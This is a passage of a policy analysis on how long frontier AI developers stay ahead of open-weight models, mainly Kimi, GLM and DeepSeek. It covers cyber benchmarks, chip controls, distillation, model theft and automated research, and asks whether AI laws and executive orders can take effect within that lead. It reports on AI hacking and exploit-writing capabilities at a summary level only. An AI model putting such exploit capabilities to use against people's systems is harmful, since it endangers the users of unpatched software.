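The two institutes do not appear to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The nearest equivalent is Moonshot's own table of scores, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 74.7% on ExploitBench, against 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot may not have run the benchmark as the institutes did, but if the scores are comparable, an open-weight model of November 2026 had nearly reached the 76% that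 the leading models averaged in July. The lag on exploit development would then be more than three months, compared with 64 days on the general index. Because GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score, ExploitBench also cannot measure its full lead. On ExploitGym, where no model in the table reaches 50%, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 20.7% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%.

Moonshot also deliberately weakened the model by cutting hacking data before it released the parameters, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The public version solves 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal cyber tests, and the unrestricted version solves 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

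Other tests from November 2026 found smaller leads. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate networks built by the testing company Vals, while Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners, completed 81%. In a test by the firm A Security, open-weight models did at least as well as every closed one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the firm planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several web applications and had models look for them as part of its own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. But the test included closed models only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and flaws in web applications may be easier to exploit than flaws in a modern browser.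 The lead in hacking could be close to zero for common tasks but several months for the hardest.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lead differ by a factor of two even for a single model. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, six months behind on CAISI's overall scale and almost seven months behind on "The Last Ones". *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

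The choice of benchmark accounts for much of the difference, and an average of several benchmarks depends on which ones it includes. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. In Moonshot's table, it also beats GPT-6 Astra at working in a computer terminal, by 65.7% to 58.2%, but loses by 39.4% to 65.8% on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge.

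Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because the open models' developers work harder to raise public scores. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of translating software between programming languages. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. All three scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, so that test could hardly have shown a lead. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index so that companies could not train on most of it.

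The measured lead also depends on what score difference counts as statistically significant. When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, it was 71 days behind by Raschka's count. Epoch AI rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, because Llama scored only about two points lower, which Epoch did not consider a significant difference.

Testers may also fail to get an open-weight model to perform at its best. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to the models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests. A criminal group with one goal and plenty of time may put more work into a model than a testing institute with dozens of benchmarks to run.

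Most of these counts start when a closed model is released, although its developer had it earlier. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2 matched it on cyber tasks. If Anthropic had the model for two months before releasing it, its lead was six months.

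Weak testing of open-weight models makes the lead look longer than it is. Tuning to public tests, generous treatment of ties and counting from release all make it look shorter, and their combined effect is probably larger. Frontier developers' actual lead is therefore likely to be somewhat longer than the headline figures.

### Whose lag matters for which danger?

Rival frontier developers are the closest followers. In Epoch AI's record of top ECI scores, OpenAI's o1 led from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it three and a half months later. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 after another 16 days. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that Epoch AI scores at 155.9 and 155.3, and Google followed two weeks later with one at 156.6. The uncertainty around each score is several times larger than these differences. Some leads have lasted longer, and Epoch AI's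 *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top as a record. The lag between rivals matters most when the danger is a race, because a company that holds back a model for safety tests may lose its lead within weeks.

Chinese laboratories have their own models before they publish them. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing it, which cuts the lag from 64 days to 52 (author's arithmetic). Moonshot also had the unrestricted version, which had stronger hacking skills. For espionage or military use by a rival state, the relevant date is when a laboratory in that state first has the capability. The date of an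 open-weight release is only the latest this could have happened.

Anyone with a server cluster gets the capability on the day of publication, so the lags in the table apply to them most directly. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. That is far too large for a home graphics card, but smaller groups can rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A group that runs a model on its own servers can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what the group does with it.

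Organised cybercrime belongs mainly in this category. The most relevant lag here is in building exploits and carrying out whole attacks, and it has mostly been longer than the lag on general benchmarks. But criminals don't need the best model if a weaker one is good enough, for example to attack users with unpatched browsers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases. Each cost about $1,000.

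People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That finding is more than a year old and predates open-weight models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the interval may have changed. The interval matters because someone acting alone, such as a person seeking help with a biological weapon, could run a model at home to keep any company from seeing what they ask.

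However, none of these measurements shows how far open-weight models trail in biology. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but it did not test whether the answers were correct. A regulator who assumes a lag of four or seven months in biology is relying on estimates from general benchmarks or hacking tests.

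## What ends the lead, and can it be prolonged?

A lead ends when followers get the same capability. They can train their own model, copy abilities from the leader's outputs, steal the leader's parameters, learn its methods, or download someone else's published model. One route often leads to another. Moonshot, for example, trains its models on rented chips and, according to its American rivals, uses their outputs as training data. It then publishes the parameters, which other followers can download. Governments and developers can delay publication by making the earlier steps harder, but they can't reverse it.

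### Training on American chips

Chinese developers get much of their compute from American chips. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that American AI computing power is about 16 times China's. China can't easily close that gap by making its own chips. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and US rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024.

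80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind on compute alone. The formula t = ln R / ln g gives the same answer if R is 16 and g, the factor by which the cost of a capability falls each year, is about 13 (author's arithmetic). That value of g is well within the published range. At that rate, a control that halved Chinese compute would add just over three months to the lag. It would add almost eight months if g were 3 and only two if g were 60, so chip controls gain less time when algorithms improve quickly.

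Chinese firms also get around the controls. In 2026, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. But most of the computing power they get despite the controls is rented. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

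Enforcement has sometimes worked. When Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But a Chinese company could still rent the servers that stayed behind. The American government has also loosened its own controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

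On 16 November 2026, the department issued an interim rule against the rental loophole. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators that were already providing it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

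The early evidence that the rule slows anyone comes from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November, quotes people familiar with two Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source thought the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. But both companies are adapting. Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe, though the rule covers large arrangements there too. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times larger.

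The rule barely restricts capabilities that need little compute. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat AlphaFold's training in under half an hour (author's arithmetic). A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous biological model of that size without a licence or smuggled chips.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower make up for some of its missing compute. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate both. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

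Distillation has become more valuable as the leaders' methods have become more expensive. American developers now use more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can copy the results without running the failed attempts. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

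Estimates of how much time distillation saves are fairly similar. Saif Khan, a researcher at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, thinks China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank for which Khan has also written, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely at all. The latter figure covers more than distillation, since a close follower can also adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. ChinaTalk also draws on the Institute for Progress's work, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they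 were independent.

Developers can limit further copying by followers, though they can't undo what has already been copied. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close an exploit that exposed their models' reasoning and have improved their detection of distillation campaigns. Anthropic also now charges for requests that its model refuses. It says its measures have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99% and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, but it warns that the effect may not last. It also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

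A source told Reuters that these defences had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. Another source said they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Two developers can therefore spend a lot on defences and gain little time if a third has a model nearly as good and protects it less. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against distillation and theft.

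### Theft, staff and ideas

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its full capabilities without having to train it, possibly before the developer has released it. The files are easy to move, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed parameters fit on a single hard drive. The thief still needs servers to run the model, but the developer can't shut down the stolen copy. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the lead over that state ends at once, while everyone else may still take as long as before to catch up.

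Better security is the obvious countermeasure to model theft, but its success is hard to measure. A company may not notice a careful theft, and if it does, it has reasons not to disclose it. Anyone who estimates the lead from public releases therefore has to assume that no follower secretly has the leader's model, and nobody outside the companies can check this.

Ideas spread through papers, blog posts, conversations and people who change jobs. They spread more slowly than stolen files, and a follower still needs compute to use them. More than half the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them are staying there to work. Researchers who know that a technique works can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. A developer can't take that knowledge back, although it loses value as better methods replace the technique.

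Developers have responded by publishing less about their methods. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they want the industry to return to its earlier openness. They think the leading Chinese and American companies already understand most general technical measurements, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They would still allow secrecy for some new breakthroughs. If they are right, much of the current secrecy keeps information from regulators without slowing any serious competitor.

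### Publication

Publication is the fastest route to the general public, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that it is irreversible. A developer can still delay publication, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, or keep the model closed.

An export control has to apply before a model's parameters are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips, rented compute and access to stronger models are plausible chokepoints because a developer needs them before it has a model to publish.

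Khawam also describes the American government's use of export controls on closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The order was crude but it took effect, whereas a similar order about Kimi K3.1 Pro would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

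American law also has little power over Chinese publishers. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would move users to Chinese models. Beijing has more direct power over its own companies. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of export controls. Companies must already register some exports while the government considers the proposal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing isn't stopping open models now but is making clear that it can (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*). If Beijing did stop them, the governance window could lengthen considerably without any action by Western regulators.

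### Could Chinese models fall nine months behind?

In November 2026, several news reports suggested that the rental rule and the defences against distillation were already slowing Chinese developers. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* combined these reports to claim that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It calls the figure an estimate but doesn't say who made it.

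The article first cites a September report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and says it estimated the lag at three to six months. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, had given Mozilla's figure as 4.4 months. The newer article also cites Reuters on the delay to GLM-5.5, Bloomberg on unused computing capacity in Asia, and The Information on DeepSeek's difficulties with defences against distillation, but it doesn't attribute the nine-month figure to any of them. The nearest number is Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware calls this a gap in "intelligence", but Epoch measured it on cyber benchmarks. Nine months is twice the midpoint of Mozilla's three-to-six-month range, so the figure may come from Khan's remark about doubling.

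Nine months is still a reasonable guess for the lag after a partly successful crackdown, since it falls between ChinaTalk's estimate of the present lag and its estimate of the lag if China couldn't follow closely. By the formula above, halving Chinese compute would lengthen a lag of six and a half months to almost ten.

But the lag would take months to grow that much. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, matching a closed model released on 1 September. Even if no better open-weight model appeared, the lag on that measure would not reach nine months until June 2027 (author's arithmetic). Moonshot may release Kimi K4 around then, and Z.ai could publish GLM-5.5 sooner.

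American open-weight models also limit how far the chip controls and the rental rule can prolong the lead, because neither applies to American companies such as Amazon. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. If Chinese models fell nine months behind and American ones didn't, a criminal could still download an equally capable American model after about six months. The longer Chinese lag would matter most for the lead over the Chinese state, which is a separate concern from how soon everyone has the capability.

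### Automated research

Frontier developers could also extend their lead by moving faster. They increasingly use AI in their research, and they can use their best models before anyone else can. If those models help them build better ones, followers may fall further behind even without a new law.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a developer's own research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause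 the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but this figure is based on their own impressions. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

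If the leader doubles its pace and a follower four months behind keeps its old pace, the lag stays at four months for the first four months, because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching eight months a year after the acceleration began (author's arithmetic). If the follower speeds up equally, the lag shrinks.

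A discovery such as a better training method produces the performance effect while only the leader has it, and the access effect once it spreads. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving others a "roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also gave commercial reasons and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

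Automated research would therefore lengthen the lead but make it harder for regulators to see. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when these models are counted. New dangers could also appear faster. If capabilities arrive twice as often and each lead lasts twice as long, regulators will have four times as many windows open at once (author's arithmetic).

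### Using a longer lead

Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to have more influence in international negotiations. They also want it to prepare for a possible slowdown. The government would first specify when automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, it would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would have little downside if a slowdown proved unnecessary.

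A longer lead makes such a slowdown easier to accept. If g is 13, a leader that gave up half its compute would lose about three months of its lead over a follower whose compute stayed the same (author's arithmetic). ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases might shorten the lead even less, because if American developers held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. Delaying releases works only to the extent that followers depend on the leaders, and it fails if one leader keeps releasing models while the others wait.

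The main objection to prolonging the lead is that it encourages rivals to build their own supply chains. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term but that China could become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. The United States would then have lost its best means of lengthening later windows. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that sweeping controls may drive allies and neutral countries to develop alternatives too.

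Blocking distillation could have a similar effect. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason is that a company that copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will struggle to overtake it. If American developers block distillation, they might force Chinese developers to do the original research that would let them take the lead.

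Supporters of controls can reply that independence takes a long time. Chinese-made memory went into only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, while Tom's Hardware gives 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin. Selling China more chips would not necessarily keep it dependent either. After the United States approved sales of the H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. But China had faced American controls for years by then, so its caution may have been a response to them.

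The reply is convincing for the next year or two but less so after that. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If the most dangerous capabilities arrive soon, as METR's findings make more plausible, a few extra months now may be worth the loss of influence later. If they are a decade away, the controls could become ineffective before governments need them most.

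## Can institutions set standards before the lead runs out?

A new law for each dangerous capability would nearly always come too late. The lead over open-weight models is between three and nine months, depending on who measures it and how well American controls work. The fastest major AI law so far took about a year to go from a bill to a binding duty. Governments have quicker instruments, but most are not binding. The governance window argument therefore depends mainly on laws that are already in force when a capability arrives.

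### The timing test

A rule made in response to a capability arrives in time only if

d + m + b ≤ L

where d is the delay before regulators learn of the capability, m is the time they take to make the rule, b is the time from then until the rule binds anyone, and L is the lead. Both sides count from the day when a developer first has the capability. Take the developer from the first chapter, which has a nine-month lead and tells the government about its new model after four months. The government then has five months for m and b together. If the lead were four months, the news would reach the government on the day the followers caught up.

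A rule that takes effect after the lead has run out may still do some good, because it will cover the same developers' later models. But it can't prevent anyone from obtaining the capability that prompted it.

The easiest term to reduce is probably d. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The request isn't binding, and a new capability may not cause an incident until long after it has spread. Even if d were zero, m and b would still have to fit within the lead.

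### How long do AI laws take?

The table shows the time from the first published draft or bill to the date when duties become binding (author's arithmetic). This is m + b, so it excludes the time lawmakers took to notice the problem.

| Law or bill | First proposed | Binding from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 51 (63 to enforcement) |
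| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | Never in its original form; replacement from January 2027 | About 33 to the replacement |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | Neither was law at the end of 2025 | More than 10 |
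| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026 | Audits from 2028 | At least 19 after passage |
| US FRONTIER Act | June 2026 (draft) | Still a bill in December 2026 | 6 so far |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added these during the negotiations. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Even counting from ChatGPT's release, Europe took 32 months to impose duties and 44 months to gain the power to enforce them (author's arithmetic).

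The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, take effect later still, partly because they depend on technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, and companies still didn't have the finished details they needed to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement, which took eight months to become law and was finalized in late July 2026, days before the original deadline.

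California's SB 53 was the fastest, and its most important part took even less time than the table suggests. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 but added its main duties for frontier developers only in July. These duties require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They became binding in January 2026, less than six months after they entered the bill, which is short enough to fit within a nine-month lead. But much of the work was done before those six months. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and then convened a group of experts whose report informed SB 53.

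New York's lawmakers were quick too, and passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, and developers then have another year before it binds them. That final year is more than half of the 22 months between the bill's introduction and the law taking effect, and legislators can choose how long this last period is. They have reasons to make it long, because companies need time to comply and the state needs time to find people who can check whether they have. Illinois will not require audits under SB 315 until 2028, when suitable auditors may be easier to find.

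Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that governments cannot build this kind of expertise in days or even months. He expects the most serious regulation, if it proves necessary, to fall to the federal government, which has far more capacity than any state. He wants it to start hiring and learning now. On his view, a law can become legally binding well before anyone is competent to enforce it, so the real b is longer than the official one.

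A law can also be replaced before it takes effect. Colorado adopted its AI Act in May 2024 and then postponed it. In May 2026, with lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department pending, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

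Most bills never become law, so a table made up largely of successes gives too favorable a picture. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about one in nine (author's arithmetic), and most of them had nothing to do with frontier models. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405, on AI auditors, was still a bill when OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026, more than 18 months after it was introduced.

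Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session. If it passes then, Utah will have lost at least a year, long enough for an open-weight model to match the best closed model of the previous winter.

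### The FRONTIER Act

Congress started faster than most legislatures but has not finished. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that its hacking abilities had persuaded her to support a federal bill. On 4 June, she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They could move quickly because Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and because, as Bullock notes, some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53.

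According to Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks collecting feedback, then introduced the parts on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates the introduction to 23 July and in September still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

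The bill would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to retain an outside organisation to assess their risks continuously. But several of these duties would need further rules. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set both minimum requirements for the frameworks and terms for licensing the outside assessors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

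The main obstacle to the bill has been a dispute about state law. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which some people who otherwise wanted federal rules opposed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. A letter opposing it drew signatures from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. The July bill was narrower, barring new state obligations only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

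On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. The current Congress ends that month, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives (author's arithmetic). According to the National Law Review analysis, the filibuster favours proposals with bipartisan appeal, including the FRONTIER Act. The Act would lose much of that advantage if its Republican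 sponsor left. The analysis also warns that many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

Even if the president signed the bill on the new Congress's first day, the minimum requirements for safety frameworks would not be due until early July 2027, about 15 months after Anthropic announced Mythos (author's arithmetic). That is longer than the longest estimate of the present lead over open-weight models.

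The dispute over state law matters for the timing test because states have legislated faster than the federal government. On 1 December, Fiefia said of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Three years would be long enough for nine consecutive four-month leads (author's arithmetic). On the same panel, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules are costly for companies, especially small ones. Bullock thinks it is reasonable to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects if the federal rules are strong. The June draft risked displacing many more state laws than it replaced.

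### Faster routes

Governments that can't wait for a law have several alternatives, which differ in how much legal force they give up and in whether anyone can sustain them.

#### Executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement and days after the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their most capable cyber models before release. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished on time.

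The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers that take part give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Early access reduces d because the government learns of a capability before the public does, but it does not expand what the government can then require.

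The White House also declined to publish the framework when it briefed companies on it in August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). A company outside the briefing could hardly decide whether to opt in to a standard it hadn't read. Even if the classified tests had to stay secret, the government could have published the procedure around them.

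Some orders have more force than this one. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a law on defence production to make developers report their largest training runs. But less than 15 months later, his successor revoked it on his first day in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. Presidents can issue orders quickly because they don't need Congress's approval, which also means the next president can revoke them without it.

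#### Existing legal powers

The most forceful quick action of 2026 was the Commerce Department's 12 June export control order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It came about two months after the first Mythos announcement and bound Anthropic immediately. Judged on timing alone, it easily passes the test.

Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but he worries that the government seemed surprised and had to use powers not designed for frontier AI, on possibly doubtful legal grounds and without due process for the company. Such powers can stop access to a model, but they are badly suited to setting standards for how developers should test or secure their models. The order responded to a particular danger and left no standard for the next developer to follow.

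The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a specific power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. One followed by the other would last about four and a half months (author's arithmetic), slightly longer than the average lead over open-weight models on general benchmarks. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. This power would be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, so officials could no longer resort to export controls if the new procedure proved too slow.

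#### The White House accord

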